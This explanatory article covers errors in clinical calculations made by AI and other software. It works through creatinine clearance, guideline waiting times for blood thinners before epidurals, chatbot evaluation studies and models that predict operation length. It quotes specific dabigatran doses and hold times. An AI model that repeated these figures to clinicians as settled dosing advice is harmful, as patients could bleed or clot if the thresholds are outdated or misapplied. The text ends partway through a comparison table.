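# Errors in AI decision support for clinical calculations and anaesthesia timing

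## Clinical calculations and the software that performs them

A clinical calculation turns a patient's data into a number or a time for that patient's care, such as a dose, a risk score, an estimate of kidney function or the hours to wait before a procedure. Software has long done much of this work as decision support, which means it gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and the clinician decides. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are newer. Developers train them on text, and they generate an answer piece by piece instead of running a fixed formula.

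In an invented case, a woman of 80 who weighs 60 kg takes dabigatran, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke, and she now needs an epidural. Epidurals and spinal anaesthetics, in which the anaesthetist injects a drug close to the spinal cord, are called neuraxial blocks. Someone on the team types her details into a chatbot and asks for the hold time, which is how long they must wait after her last capsule before the epidural. If the hold time is too short, the needle can start a bleed inside the spinal canal, a closed space where the blood presses on nerves. The US label for dabigatran, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (revised June 2025), has a boxed warning that such bleeds can cause permanent paralysis. The same box warns that stopping the drug prematurely raises the risk of clots, so a needlessly long wait is not a safe default either.

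In March 2026, Willson, Thind and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 on 25 invented cases of this general kind (*Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They chose the subject partly because the right wait varies with the drug, how often the patient takes it and how well the patient's kidneys work.

### Questions with a checkable answer

The hold time is one of many clinical calculations. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests LLMs on 55 calculators popular with clinicians, sorted into 36 equations and 19 scoring rules. An equation takes in measurements, and sometimes categories such as sex, and usually returns a decimal number. Three of the 36 instead return a date or a length of time, such as the estimated due date of a pregnancy. A scoring rule adds up points. The HEART score gives two points for an age over 65, one for an age from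 45 to 64, and two for a significant change in one segment of the heart tracing. The equations need between one and seven facts about the patient, and the scoring rules need between three and 31. A scoring rule may therefore require only simple addition but still offer many chances to misread a note.

A timing rule uses branching logic. Under the FDA label, adults stop dabigatran one to two days before surgery if their creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, is at least 50 millilitres per minute, and three to five days before if it is lower. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) counts such logic as a form of medical calculator, alongside equations and scores.

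Two careful people who apply the same equation, scoring rule or timing rule to the same patient data should get the same number or stated range. Khandekar and colleagues could therefore mark answers mechanically, requiring scores and dates to match the reference value exactly and the results of other equations to fall within 5% of it.

A prediction can't be checked in the same way as a calculation. If a model forecasts that an operation will last 95 minutes and it lasts 120, nobody can identify a mistake in the arithmetic that caused the difference, and the forecast may even have been the best one possible at the time. A model can give a range of likely durations, and it should be judged over many operations by how far off it usually is and how often the true duration falls inside the range. Some tools involve both calculation and prediction. The Caprini score, which estimates the risk of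 a clot in a vein, has a correct total for each patient, and an LLM can add up the points wrongly. But even a correct total can't show whether a particular patient will have a clot.

### Half-life and the length of a wait

Behind most hold times stands the half-life, the time in which the amount of a drug in the body falls by half. After n half-lives the fraction left is

$$\text{fraction left} = \frac{1}{2^{n}}$$

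which gives 50% after one half-life, 25% after two and about 3% after five. That last figure is the source of a common rule. Horlocker, Vandermeuelen and colleagues (2018), in *Regional Anesthesia in the Patient Receiving Antithrombotic or Thrombolytic Therapy*, the fourth edition of the American guideline on the subject, recommended five half-lives between the last full treatment dose and a neuraxial block, long enough for 97% of the blood-thinning effect to go. For the lower doses that doctors give to prevent clots, they thought two half-lives sufficient. (The society behind it has since replaced that edition with ASRA Pain Medicine's *Regional Anesthesia in the Patient Receiving Antithrombotic or Thrombolytic Therapy* (2025), the fifth.)

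If a hypothetical drug has a half-life of 12 hours, five half-lives take 60 hours. If the patient's kidneys are failing and the half-life doubles to 24 hours, only 2.5 half-lives have passed at 60 hours. Since 1/2^2.5 is about 0.18, 18% of the drug is still present, between five and six times as much as would remain after five half-lives. The correct wait for this patient is 120 hours. Someone who answers "60 hours" has chosen the correct rule and multiplied correctly, but has used the half-life for a patient with healthy kidneys.

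Dabigatran behaves much like the invented drug because the kidneys clear most of it. The FDA label lists an average half-life of 13 hours with normal kidney function, 15 with mild impairment, 18 with moderate impairment and 27 with severe impairment (a clearance of 15 to 30). Five half-lives therefore range from 65 to 135 hours. A patient with severe impairment who waits only 65 hours still has about 19% of the drug in the body. The formula gives only the fraction remaining, and such patients start from a higher level, because the same dose produces about twice the normal peak.

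This kind of arithmetic informs a timing rule but does not determine it alone. According to the label, the exact time at which the drug's effect is low enough for an epidural in a given patient is unknown, and Horlocker and colleagues deliberately chose longer waits where evidence was thin. An answer to the question about the 80-year-old can be checked against what the current guideline prescribes for her, which need not equal five half-lives.

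### A worked example: creatinine clearance

To apply any of these rules the team needs the woman's creatinine clearance. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove, so a high level in the blood suggests that they are working poorly. The usual formula is the one that Cockcroft and Gault published in 1976, and ClinCalc's *Creatinine Clearance Calculator* notes that the vast majority of drugs on the market still rely on it for dose adjustment:

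$$\text{clearance (mL/min)} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight in kg}}{72 \times \text{creatinine in mg/dL}} \times 0.85 \text{ if female}$$

Her blood creatinine is 1.4 mg/dL. The top line is (140 − 80) × 60 = 3,600, the bottom line is 72 × 1.4 = 100.8, and the division gives 35.7. Multiplying by 0.85, because she is a woman, gives 30.4 mL/min.

For patients who take dabigatran for an irregular heartbeat, the FDA label recommends 150 mg twice daily if creatinine clearance is above 30 mL/min and 75 mg twice daily if it is from 15 to 30. The patient's clearance is just above 30, so quite small changes to the inputs move her into the lower dose range.

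| Change to the inputs | Result (mL/min) | Side of the threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | above |
| Factor for women left out | 35.7 | above |
| Creatinine 1.5 instead of 1.4 | 28.3 | below |
| Weight 59 kg instead of 60 | 29.9 | below |
| Age 81 instead of 80 | 29.9 | below |
| Weight of 132 lb entered as kilograms | 66.8 | above |

Leaving out the factor for women does not change her dose, because her calculated clearance is above 30 either way. If her creatinine were 1.5, the same omission would raise the result from 28.3 to 33.3 and double the dose. Confusing pounds with kilograms does not change her dose either, but it puts the result above the other threshold, 50, and so shortens the label's interval before surgery from 3–5 days to 1–2 days. The effect of an error depends on where the patient's clearance lies relative to the thresholds and on which rule uses the result.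 NYSORA's *Managing DOACs for neuraxial and nerve block procedures* summarises the 2025 guideline as setting a 120-hour hold on dabigatran for anyone with a clearance under 50, so misreading a creatinine of 1.4 as 1.5 would not change the timing of the epidural.

A percentage tolerance can therefore accept an error that changes the dose. A 5% margin around 30.4 runs from 28.8 to 31.9, so an answer of 29.9 for this woman would pass Khandekar and colleagues' test. A clinician who applied the label to that figure would halve her dose.

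Somebody can check that 30.4 follows from the equation, but the equation only estimates her kidney function. The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* points out that the equation rests on data from 249 white men and that the 15% reduction for women was estimated, not measured. Laboratories have also standardised their creatinine tests since 1976, which lowered the average reading by 12%, a bigger shift than the one between 1.5 and 1.4 in the table. For these and other reasons, the foundation now recommends newer equations for decisions about medicines. Software that applies the threshold literally will treat 30.4 and 28.3 differently, whereas a good clinician would see them as the same borderline result and think about the patient.

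### How three kinds of software produce a number

A deterministic calculator applies a fixed formula to a few typed fields and always returns the same output for the same input. MSD Manuals' *Creatinine Clearance Estimate by Cockcroft-Gault Equation* is an example. The user enters sex, age, weight and creatinine, and the calculator always returns 30.4 for the 80-year-old woman's values. The page displays the equation, including the 0.85 factor, next to the result. It also includes a reminder to verify the unit of weight and a note that the estimate holds only if the creatinine level is stable, which the program cannot test.

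A deterministic calculator that contains an error gives the same wrong answer every time. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) documents more than 20 errors in the calculator programs supplied with *MedCalc-Bench*, including wrong coefficients in well-known formulas. Deterministic calculators can also disagree with each other. The MSD Manuals page specifies lean body weight, whereas the original study, as ClinCalc reports, used actual weight. MDCalc, a widely used calculator website, chooses between actual, ideal and adjusted weight based on the patient's weight relative to height. Somebody has to decide which weight to enter, and that decision can change the result by more than the slips in the table.

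A statistical model trained on records also takes in a fixed list of fields, such as the type of operation, the surgeon, and the patient's age and weight. Its developers give a training program the records of many past patients instead of writing the formula themselves. The program adjusts numerical weights until the model's outputs match what happened to those patients as closely as possible. The model then applies the weights to a new patient's data to produce an expected duration or a probability. The weights normally stay fixed, so the same input gives the same output until the hospital retrains or updates the model. Its characteristic weakness is that it can only reflect the patients in its records. The line between such a model and a fixed formula is blurred, since Cockcroft and Gault fitted their equation to data from 249 patients and clinicians today use that fit unchanged.

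LLMs are attractive because they can work from free text, such as a typed question, a pasted note or a whole guideline, whereas somebody has to find the creatinine in the record before a calculator can use it. The model breaks the text into small pieces called tokens, calculates a probability for every token that might come next, picks one (usually by a weighted random draw), adds it to the text and repeats the process. It generates the digits of a waiting time in the same way as the words around them. Suppose, with made-up figures, that after "stop dabigatran" and a few more words the model gives "120 hours" a probability of 80% and "72 hours" most of the rest. With a weighted random draw, close to one in five users asking an identical question will read "72 hours". *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six chatbots and similar tools between July and September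 2025, in which repeating a question to the same system produced materially different antibiotic doses. The paper attributes this to the probabilistic way LLMs generate language.

Their paper also shows how a model can display its working and still get the answer wrong. Hambrick and colleagues asked about meropenem, an antibiotic, for a two-year-old who weighed 10 kg and was on continuous kidney replacement, a form of dialysis. The free version of Claude (listed in the paper as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4") correctly scaled the machine's clearance to the child's body size and used standard equations for the half-life. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, without showing how that followed, and equated this with 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the correct figure of 1.3 to 1.7. The dose was also far below the 80 to 120 mg per kilogram per day that the researchers took from the literature.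 They worry that the equations would convince a reader in a hurry, and that such an answer may be more dangerous than none. Their concern seems justified, because a deterministic calculator runs the formula it displays, whereas an LLM generates the formula as text, and the number after the equals sign may not follow from it. Some chatbots can avoid this problem with a tool call, in which separate software does the arithmetic and the model copies back the result, though the model still has to supply the right numbers.

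### How many clinicians use these systems

The most cited figure for physicians' use of AI comes from an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 1,692 US physicians, conducted between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, stated that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, and Willson and colleagues repeat the number in that sense. The full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), defines the 81% more loosely, as "any awareness or use". Of the 1,342 physicians who answered that question, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their work and another 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered. The 72% is the better figure for actual use. It is up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, although the AMA changed the options between surveys and all the figures are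 self-reported.

The 72% figure covers AI of every sort, including software that drafts visit notes or translates. The share most relevant to the woman with the epidural is the 39% who use AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, since a question about a guideline's hold time would naturally fall under that heading. That share has tripled since 2024. A smaller share, 17%, use AI to assist with diagnosis. The published breakdown has no separate line for working out doses, scores or waiting times, so it doesn't show how often physicians ask an LLM for a number and then act on it.

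## Waiting times for blood thinners before spinal and epidural anaesthesia

Bleeding into the spinal canal after a spinal or epidural block is very rare. *Perioperative management of patients on direct oral anticoagulants* puts the rate at about 1 in 220,000 epidurals and 1 in 320,000 spinal anaesthetics, while *Therapeutic Dilemma in Epidural Catheter Removal During Dual Antiplatelet Therapy and Anticoagulation* (Lousada, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites 1 in 150,000 epidurals. These are averages across all kinds of patients. A clotting disorder, repeated needle attempts or treatment with heparin (an injected blood thinner) can raise the risk up to a hundredfold. Patients who develop symptoms seldom recover completely.

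*A narrative review on central neuraxial blocks and direct oral anticoagulants* describes one such bleed from a drug trial. A 74-year-old woman who weighed 41 kg had a knee replaced and received 40 mg of enoxaparin, a form of heparin, to prevent clots. Her doctors removed the epidural catheter, the fine tube that delivers the anaesthetic, 12 hours after a dose and gave the next injection six hours later. Both intervals would meet the current American waiting times for that dose, but she still bled and needed surgery to relieve the pressure. Her creatinine clearance, which no one calculated until later, was 26 mL/min.

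Longer waits for everybody would prevent some of these bleeds but cause more clots. The same narrative review suggests that for patients at high risk of clots, it may be safer to stop the drug for only four half-lives and operate without a neuraxial block.

No trial has established the right balance. According to ASRA Pain Medicine, the American society that publishes the guideline, spinal bleeds are too rare for a randomised study and no laboratory model exists. Its experts instead relied on case reports, pharmacology and what surgeons know about bleeding, and graded the strength of each recommendation. Researchers who mark a chatbot's hold time right or wrong are therefore comparing it with considered expert judgement.

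### How the 2025 guideline sets the wait

The guideline's fifth edition, published in January 2025, bases the hold time on the drug, the dose, the patient's kidney function and the type of block. *Anticoagulation Pauses and Anesthetic Options* (Selvamani and Sondekoppam, 2026) lists the guideline's times in a table beside those of five other sources. A selection from the American column follows.

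| Drug | Wait before a neuraxial or deep nerve block | Wait before restarting, after catheter removal |
|---|---|---|
| Rivaroxaban or edoxaban, low dose | 24 h | 6 h |
| Apixaban, low dose | 36 h | 6 h |
| Any of these three, high dose | at least 72 h | 24 h |
| Dabigatran, clearance 50 mL/min or more | 72 h | 6 h (low dose) or 24 h (high dose) |
| Dabigatran, clearance 30–49 mL/min | 120 h | 6 h (low dose) or 24 h (high dose) |
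| Enoxaparin and similar heparins, low dose | at least 12 h | at least 4 h |
| Enoxaparin and similar heparins, high dose | at least 24 h | at least 4 h |
| Clopidogrel | 5–7 days | none, or 6 h before a large first dose |

Earlier editions of the guideline used the terms "prophylactic" and "therapeutic" for doses. Sandy Kopp, the guideline's first author, explained at a press briefing covered by Anesthesiology News that the same dose can be either, depending on the patient's illnesses and the reason for the drug, so the society switched to "low" and "high". A chatbot still has to work out whether a dose is low or high from the drug's name, the number of milligrams and the frequency.

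The kind of block matters because a doctor can press on a bleed near the skin but not on one deep in the body or inside the spinal canal. A separate guideline covers procedures in pain clinics and sorts them into low, intermediate and high risk. *Hold it to be "safe"* points out that this guideline does not direct doctors to stop blood thinners routinely for low-risk procedures, such as using heat to deaden the nerve to a small joint in the lower back, although many doctors stop them anyway.

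A blood test can also show whether enough of the drug has cleared. According to Willson and colleagues, the guideline accepts a neuraxial block if the level of apixaban, rivaroxaban or edoxaban is below 30 nanograms per millilitre, or if anti-Xa activity, a measure of how strongly these drugs are still blocking clotting, is 0.1 units per millilitre or less. These thresholds do not cover dabigatran, which acts on a different clotting protein. Kopp said that not every patient who keeps to the recommended waiting times needs a test.

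Restart times are based on how long the body takes to seal a puncture. *Avoiding the Hematoma*, the International Anesthesia Research Society's summary of the previous edition, gives eight hours as the time a stable clot takes to form. Restarting a blood thinner too early can therefore cause the same bleed as stopping it too late.

The table gives a wait of 120 hours for the 80-year-old woman on dabigatran, whose creatinine clearance came to 30.4 mL/min and whose 150 mg twice a day counts as a high dose. If she takes her last capsule at 8 a.m. on Monday, the anaesthetist can place the epidural from 8 a.m. on Saturday. If the catheter stays in for two days, until Monday morning, she can restart dabigatran at 8 a.m. on Tuesday at the earliest, eight days after her last dose, and the gap leaves her without the drug's protection against stroke.

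Her clearance is also at the bottom of its band. If it fell below 30, NYSORA's summary would still give a wait of 120 hours, but Selvamani and Sondekoppam's table has no entry for dabigatran that low. The 2018 edition, which Guideline Central reproduces, advised against neuraxial blocks at that level and warned that estimated clearance tends to overestimate kidney function. Under that advice, a creatinine of 1.5 instead of 1.4 would rule out the epidural. A chatbot that answers "120 hours" gives the right number for her but leaves out how close she is to the cutoff, which is what an anaesthetist would most want to know.

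### Old editions and rival guidelines

Under the 2018 edition, patients stopped apixaban and rivaroxaban 72 hours before a neuraxial block, whatever the dose. They stopped dabigatran 72 hours before the block if their creatinine clearance was 80 mL/min or more, 96 hours before if it was 50 to 79, and 120 hours before if it was 30 to 49. The experts named no safe drug level for any of the three drugs, and patients waited six hours after the block before restarting them. The 2025 edition shortened several of the waits before the block and lengthened the wait before restarting from six hours to 24 for patients on a high dose. An LLM that has learned the old rules but not the new ones will tend to recommend too long a wait before the block and too short a wait after it.

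Other bodies also set different times for the same patient. For high-dose dabigatran, Selvamani and Sondekoppam's table lists a European waiting time of 72 hours and does not divide it by kidney function. An answer of "72 hours" for the 80-year-old would therefore match the European entry but be two days shorter than the American one. The University of Washington's *Management of Antithrombotic Therapy for Neuraxial and Peripheral Nerve Procedures* (2024) sets no waiting time before a block for patients who receive 5,000 units of heparin under the skin every eight or 12 hours, while the American guideline recommends four to six hours.

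ASRA disagrees most sharply with specialists in heart disease and clotting. Their schedules, based on the PAUSE study, stop the drug about 60 to 68 hours before surgery with a high bleeding risk, whereas ASRA's minimum is 72 hours. Suleiman, Sauer and colleagues (2025) regard a pilot trial, PAUSE-2, as preliminary evidence that the specialists' approach is feasible for neuraxial blocks too. But *Perioperative management of patients on direct oral anticoagulants* cites two studies in which 48 hours was not reliably long enough for the effect to wear off in around 15% of patients. Selvamani and Sondekoppam attribute the gap to the consequences of a bleed. A surgeon can usually find and treat bleeding in a wound, but a bleed in the spinal canal may go unnoticed until the damage is permanent. Lobo (2025) compares the American and European documents in *Block and Load* and finds the American one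 more conservative and more reliant on fixed intervals.

A question that doesn't name the guideline can have several defensible answers, and a chatbot's score measures its agreement with one of them.

### Two chatbots in March 2026

Willson and colleagues used the 2025 American guideline as their answer key. Experts in anaesthesia and pain medicine wrote the 25 vignettes, varying the drug, how often the patient took it, kidney function, the procedure's risk class and, in some, its urgency. Three reviewers put every vignette to ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 through the public websites, asking once when to stop the drug and once when to restart it. They did this within one week, working from different places and devices and in private browser windows to limit the influence of earlier searches. The prompts contained no example answers and no instruction to reason step by step. Beforehand, the reviewers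 asked each chatbot whether it was familiar with the 2025 guideline but did not score the replies.

They then sorted the responses into four groups.

| Response | ChatGPT 5.3 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the guideline | 64% (32 of 50) | 62% (31 of 50) |
| Dangerous error: time too short | 20% (10) | 12% (6) |
| Over-cautious error: time too long | 0% (0) | 22% (11) |
| Omission: no specific time | 16% (8) | 4% (2) |

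The two systems look equally good in the top row of the table but differ in the other rows. ChatGPT gave a wrong time in 10 of the 42 answers that specified one, and all 10 were too short. Gemini was wrong more often, in 17 of 48, but most of its wrong times were too long. Overall, nearly one in four of ChatGPT's specific times were too short, compared with one in eight of Gemini's.

The difference in dangerous errors, 20% against 12%, could be due to chance. With so few cases, a gap at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the two models were equally prone to such errors (p = 0.275). The difference in over-cautious errors is much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.0004), and the difference in omissions is just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.046).

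### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

To compare the two error profiles, somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Let D stand for the average harm from a hold time that is too short and C for the average harm from one that is too long, and suppose for the moment that omissions do no harm because the clinician looks up the rule. Over 100 questions, ChatGPT's errors would cost 20D and Gemini's 12D + 22C. Gemini is then the safer of the two if

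$$12D + 22C < 20D, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad C < \tfrac{8}{22}\,D \approx 0.36\,D$$

So Gemini does better as long as an over-cautious error causes less than about a third as much harm as a dangerous one. If omissions also cause harm, the comparison favours Gemini more, because it had fewer of them.

Nobody has measured the ratio, though most anaesthetists would probably accept that condition for most patients, given the harm a spinal bleed does. Selvamani and Sondekoppam say that the consequences of prolonging an interruption solely to allow a neuraxial block are unknown. Willson and colleagues also treat over-caution as potentially harmful, particularly for patients who take drugs such as clopidogrel for heart disease or after a stroke, because extra days without the drug can lead to a blocked artery.

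For some patients, waiting too long may even do more harm than waiting too little. Lousada and colleagues describe a man of 56 whose liver artery was injured during an operation. Doctors opened the artery with a stent, a small metal tube, and gave him aspirin and clopidogrel to keep it from clotting. A week later the skin around his epidural catheter became inflamed, so the catheter had to come out before an infection could reach the spinal canal. The guideline recommends stopping clopidogrel five to seven days beforehand. His doctors thought that stopping it for that long would probably block the stent and destroy what remained of his liver's blood supply. They stopped both drugs for 24 hours, removed the catheter, restarted the drugs two hours later and checked his legs for signs of a bleed over the next two days. He recovered without nerve damage. Lousada and colleagues stress that one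 good outcome doesn't make the shorter wait safe. But Willson and colleagues' scheme would have counted "24 hours" as a dangerous error and "five to seven days" as a match, even though his doctors judged the longer wait to be worse for him.

The categories also don't reflect the size of an error. The FDA label's half-life for moderate kidney impairment is 18 hours, so the 80-year-old would have about 40% of her dabigatran left after 24 hours, about 2.5% after 96 hours and about 1% after the full 120 hours. Answers of "24 hours" and "96 hours" would both be counted as dangerous errors, though only the first would lead to the needle going in while the drug was still working strongly. Willson and colleagues don't report how many hours their models were off by, which would have been a better measure of the danger than the number of errors.

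### Weak points in the study

Willson and colleagues report 150 responses per model, from three people each asking two questions about 25 vignettes. But they give their results out of 50 and don't explain how they combined the three people's answers. They may have taken the majority answer, agreed on a single grade, or used one reviewer's data. The method would matter less if all three people had received the same answers. ChatGPT's results did not differ significantly between users (p = 0.087), but Gemini's did (p = 0.0073), so one user may have had better results than Gemini's reported 62% and another worse.

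The definitions are also loose. Under the methods section, a response is concordant only if both the hold time and the resumption time match exactly, but the reviewers asked for the two times in separate prompts and counted 50 responses, not 25 pairs. The same section defines a dangerous error as a hold time that is too short, while the abstract refers more generally to a recommended time that was too short. Half of the prompts were about restarting, where a short time is also dangerous, and readers can't tell how the reviewers graded those responses.

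This ambiguity makes the errors harder to explain. ChatGPT never gave a time that was too long, which counts against its answers having come from the longer hold times of 2018. Its short answers could still be restart times from that edition, which gives six hours where the new one requires 24. Gemini's over-cautious answers would fit outdated hold times. A breakdown by drug and by question would test both possible explanations, but the published results don't include one.

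Exact matching is also hard to apply because many of the guideline's times are ranges or minimums. If the rule is "at least 72 hours" and a chatbot answers "72 to 96 hours", markers could disagree about whether the answer is correct or over-cautious. The guideline also allows measuring the drug level instead of waiting a set time, but a chatbot that suggested this without naming a time might have been scored as making an omission.

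The source of the answers is also unknown. Consumer chatbots sometimes search the web before replying and sometimes rely on their training, and Willson and colleagues concede that users cannot easily tell which. A wrong time might come from outdated training data, a poor web page or the right page misapplied. Asking the chatbot does not help much, since its description of its own workings is also generated text. The preliminary question about the 2025 guideline has the same flaw, because a model can produce a statement that it knows the guideline and still get the numbers wrong.

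Private browsing made the test better controlled but less like real use, because a clinician will often be logged in to an account with a history of medical questions. The percentages describe two products in one week of March 2026. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since then, so a clinician today may get better answers or different mistakes. The study still shows that two popular chatbots, both questioned about the guideline beforehand, gave some waiting times short enough to put a patient at risk of a spinal bleed.

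### Putting the guideline in front of the model

If outdated or missing knowledge were the main cause, supplying the rules should help. The first researchers to try this used a much older model, GPT-3.5. An early report of their work appeared in Anesthesiology News' *Is AI, ChatGPT Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision Making?* (2023), and Hurley, Gupta and colleagues (2024) published the full results in *Danger, Danger, Gaston Labat!* They combined ten invented patients with 26 patterns of blood-thinner use to make 260 cases, and compared the model's judgements of the bleeding risk with correct answers based on the ASRA rules. They tested five versions of the prompt, ranging from minimal guidance to explicit instructions.

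GPT-3.5 did slightly better than chance with little guidance. With detailed prompts and the guideline's rules spelled out, its area under the curve reached 0.70. This means it still rated a randomly chosen safe case as riskier than a randomly chosen unsafe one about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results also varied between classes of drug. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these results don't show what current models can do, but few other studies have varied the guidance while keeping the patients the same.

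Later models without the guideline still made errors with it. In a study summarised by NYSORA, Corpman and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, about a dialysis patient on apixaban who needed a shoulder replacement. Misreadings of the blood-thinner guidelines were common, and none of the tools asked for further details before recommending a nerve block.

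Pascarella, Carella and colleagues (2025) obtained a far better result in *Bridging complexity*, a letter about patients with broken bones. In July 2025 they uploaded the full American and European guidelines to ChatGPT-4 and entered ten anonymised cases, mostly hip and leg fractures. Each entry gave the drug, the dose, the hours since the last dose and the creatinine clearance. They asked whether a neuraxial block was indicated and which other nerve blocks were indicated. Three members of the team, all experts in regional anaesthesia, independently reviewed every answer and judged all of them correct. The model also determined whether each dose was low or high without being told.

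The score of ten out of ten is limited evidence that the model applies waiting times accurately. The right answer about the neuraxial block was "no" in eight of the cases, so a program that always refused would have scored 80%. In seven of those eight, the patient was at least a day short of the required wait, so a model using a waiting time that was wrong by several hours would still have been marked correct. For example, a patient who took clopidogrel 12 hours ago is clearly too early for a block when the required wait is five to seven days.

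The other three cases are more telling because they are the borderline judgements that matter in practice. One patient had taken low-dose apixaban 40 hours earlier, and ChatGPT-4 correctly allowed the block. The 2025 rule is 36 hours and the 2018 rule was a flat 72, so the model was evidently not using the old edition. Another patient had taken high-dose rivaroxaban exactly 72 hours earlier, and the model allowed that block too. The third had taken low-dose rivaroxaban 24 hours earlier, which meets the usual limit, but had a clearance of only 18 mL/min. The model advised against the block, as the experts thought it should. Three cases are far too few to establish a success rate. Pascarella and colleagues acknowledge that the same prompt can produce different responses, but they do not report repeating any prompts.

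The difference between this 100% and Willson and colleagues' 64% may not be due to the uploaded guideline, because the two tests also used different models, patients and questions. A yes or no is easier to get right than a number of hours, but it is less useful for planning. If Pascarella and colleagues had entered the 80-year-old two days after her last capsule, "no" would have been correct, but her team would still not have known to book the epidural for Saturday.

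## Predicting durations and updating decisions during surgery

A forecast of how long a patient will spend in the recovery room can be more or less accurate, whereas a chatbot's hold time either matches the guideline or doesn't. The prediction error for one patient is the difference between the forecast and the actual time. Researchers usually judge a forecaster by its mean absolute error, which is the average size of these differences over many patients, regardless of whether each forecast was too long or too short.

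Suppose a program forecasts stays of 60, 90 and 110 minutes for three patients who actually stay for 70, 80 and 150 minutes. Its mean absolute error is

$$\frac{|70-60| + |80-90| + |150-110|}{3} = \frac{10+10+40}{3} = 20 \text{ minutes}$$

That figure means little without a comparison. Predicting the average stay of 100 minutes for all three patients, without using their details, would give errors of 30, 20 and 50 minutes, or 33 on average. The program's error is smaller, so the patients' details improved its predictions.

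Some of the error is unavoidable. If the third patient stayed longer because she began to vomit, and nothing in her record pointed to it, no forecaster could have foreseen the extra 40 minutes. A better program would have allowed for it if her notes mentioned vomiting after every previous anaesthetic. Researchers can't directly observe how much of an average error was avoidable. But when another method predicts more accurately with the same information or less, the difference between the two errors must have been avoidable.

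### GPT-4 Turbo against the average stay

In *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication*, Chung, Fong and colleagues (2024) tested how well the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could predict three durations from real patient records, using 1,000 cases from three Seattle hospitals for each duration. The model received the description of the planned operation and either up to ten of the latest clinicians' notes or a summary of them. With the best prompt, its predictions of recovery-room stay were off by 49 minutes on average. Predicting the average stay for every patient would have been off by 36 minutes.

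Guessing the average for every patient would therefore have cut the 49-minute error by 13 minutes. Guessing the median would have cut it by at least as much, because no other single guess gives a lower mean absolute error. The comparison was slightly unfair to GPT-4 Turbo, since the researchers calculated the average from the test patients, while the model's best prompt contained nothing about how long people usually stay at those hospitals. Other prompts included up to 50 worked examples from the same hospitals and did no better. But Chung and colleagues chose the examples so that rare answers would appear about as often as common ones, which may have misrepresented the typical stay.

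For whole hospital stays, the model's predictions were more accurate than the average, with an error of 4.5 days against 5.4. For time in intensive care, both had an error of 1.1 days. The model was much better at answering yes-or-no questions from the same kind of notes, such as whether a patient would need intensive care or die in hospital.

GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts clustered at a few fixed values and rarely went above a ceiling. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made the forecasts less clustered but no more accurate. Chung and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised typical lengths of stay from hospital websites, textbooks and journals. They also blame the way LLMs generate numbers as pieces of text, which gives the models no reliable way to settle on a value between two familiar ones. This second explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

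Recovery-room stays are also hard for software designed to predict them. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management* lists a 2021 model by Cao, built on 913 gallbladder operations to identify patients who would stay unusually long. It ranked pairs of test patients in the right order only about 61% of the time. It is not known how well the staff in Seattle would have done. Another review, *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine*, notes that a comparison with physicians would have been desirable. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so its 49-minute result is not a guide to how a current model would perform.

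### Statistical models of operating time

Hospitals forecasting operating times have more often used statistical models trained on their own records. Two studies from 2026 used the same general technique, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Spine Surgery Duration*, trained four models on spine operations performed at one hospital in Busan, South Korea, between 2010 and 2020. The models used only information available when staff book the operating room. The best model's prediction was within 30 minutes of the true duration in 53.6% of 676 test cases, compared with 39.5% for the surgeon's own estimate.

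The surgeons were easy to beat because they were, on average, 44.6 minutes too optimistic. A hospital could correct that by adding 45 minutes to every estimate. The effect is easiest to calculate with the root mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging and so gives large misses more weight. For the surgeons it was 83.5 minutes. Without the constant bias it would have been

$$\sqrt{83.5^2 - 44.6^2} \approx 71 \text{ minutes}$$

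The best model reached 54.9. By this measure, over two-fifths of the improvement needs no machine learning at all.

Ko and colleagues also tried adding facts that staff learn only later, such as the anaesthetist on duty and the drugs used, but the average error only fell from 39.2 to 39.1 minutes. Much of the remaining error probably comes from things the hospital's database doesn't record, such as scar tissue that the surgeon discovers after the first cut. Some of the apparent accuracy also came from the study's design. The main test set was a random sample, so the models trained on operations from the same years as those they predicted. When the researchers trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, as a hospital would have to, the average error rose to about 48 minutes.

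In *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model*, Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues (2026) used the harder design from the start, training their model on operations of nearly every kind at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania in 2022 and 2023, then testing it on 8,728 operations from the first four months of 2024. The model predicted the time from the patient's entry into the operating room to their exit. They compared its predictions with the estimates built into the hospital's electronic record, which mostly average the times of similar past operations.

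| Study and model | Duration predicted | Simple rival | Rival's mean absolute error | Model's mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Recovery-room stay | Average stay for everyone | 36 min | 49 min |
| Chung and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Hospital stay | Average stay for everyone | 5.4 days | 4.5 days |
| Ko and colleagues, decision trees | Spine surgery | Surgeon's estimate | 59.8 min | 39.2 min |
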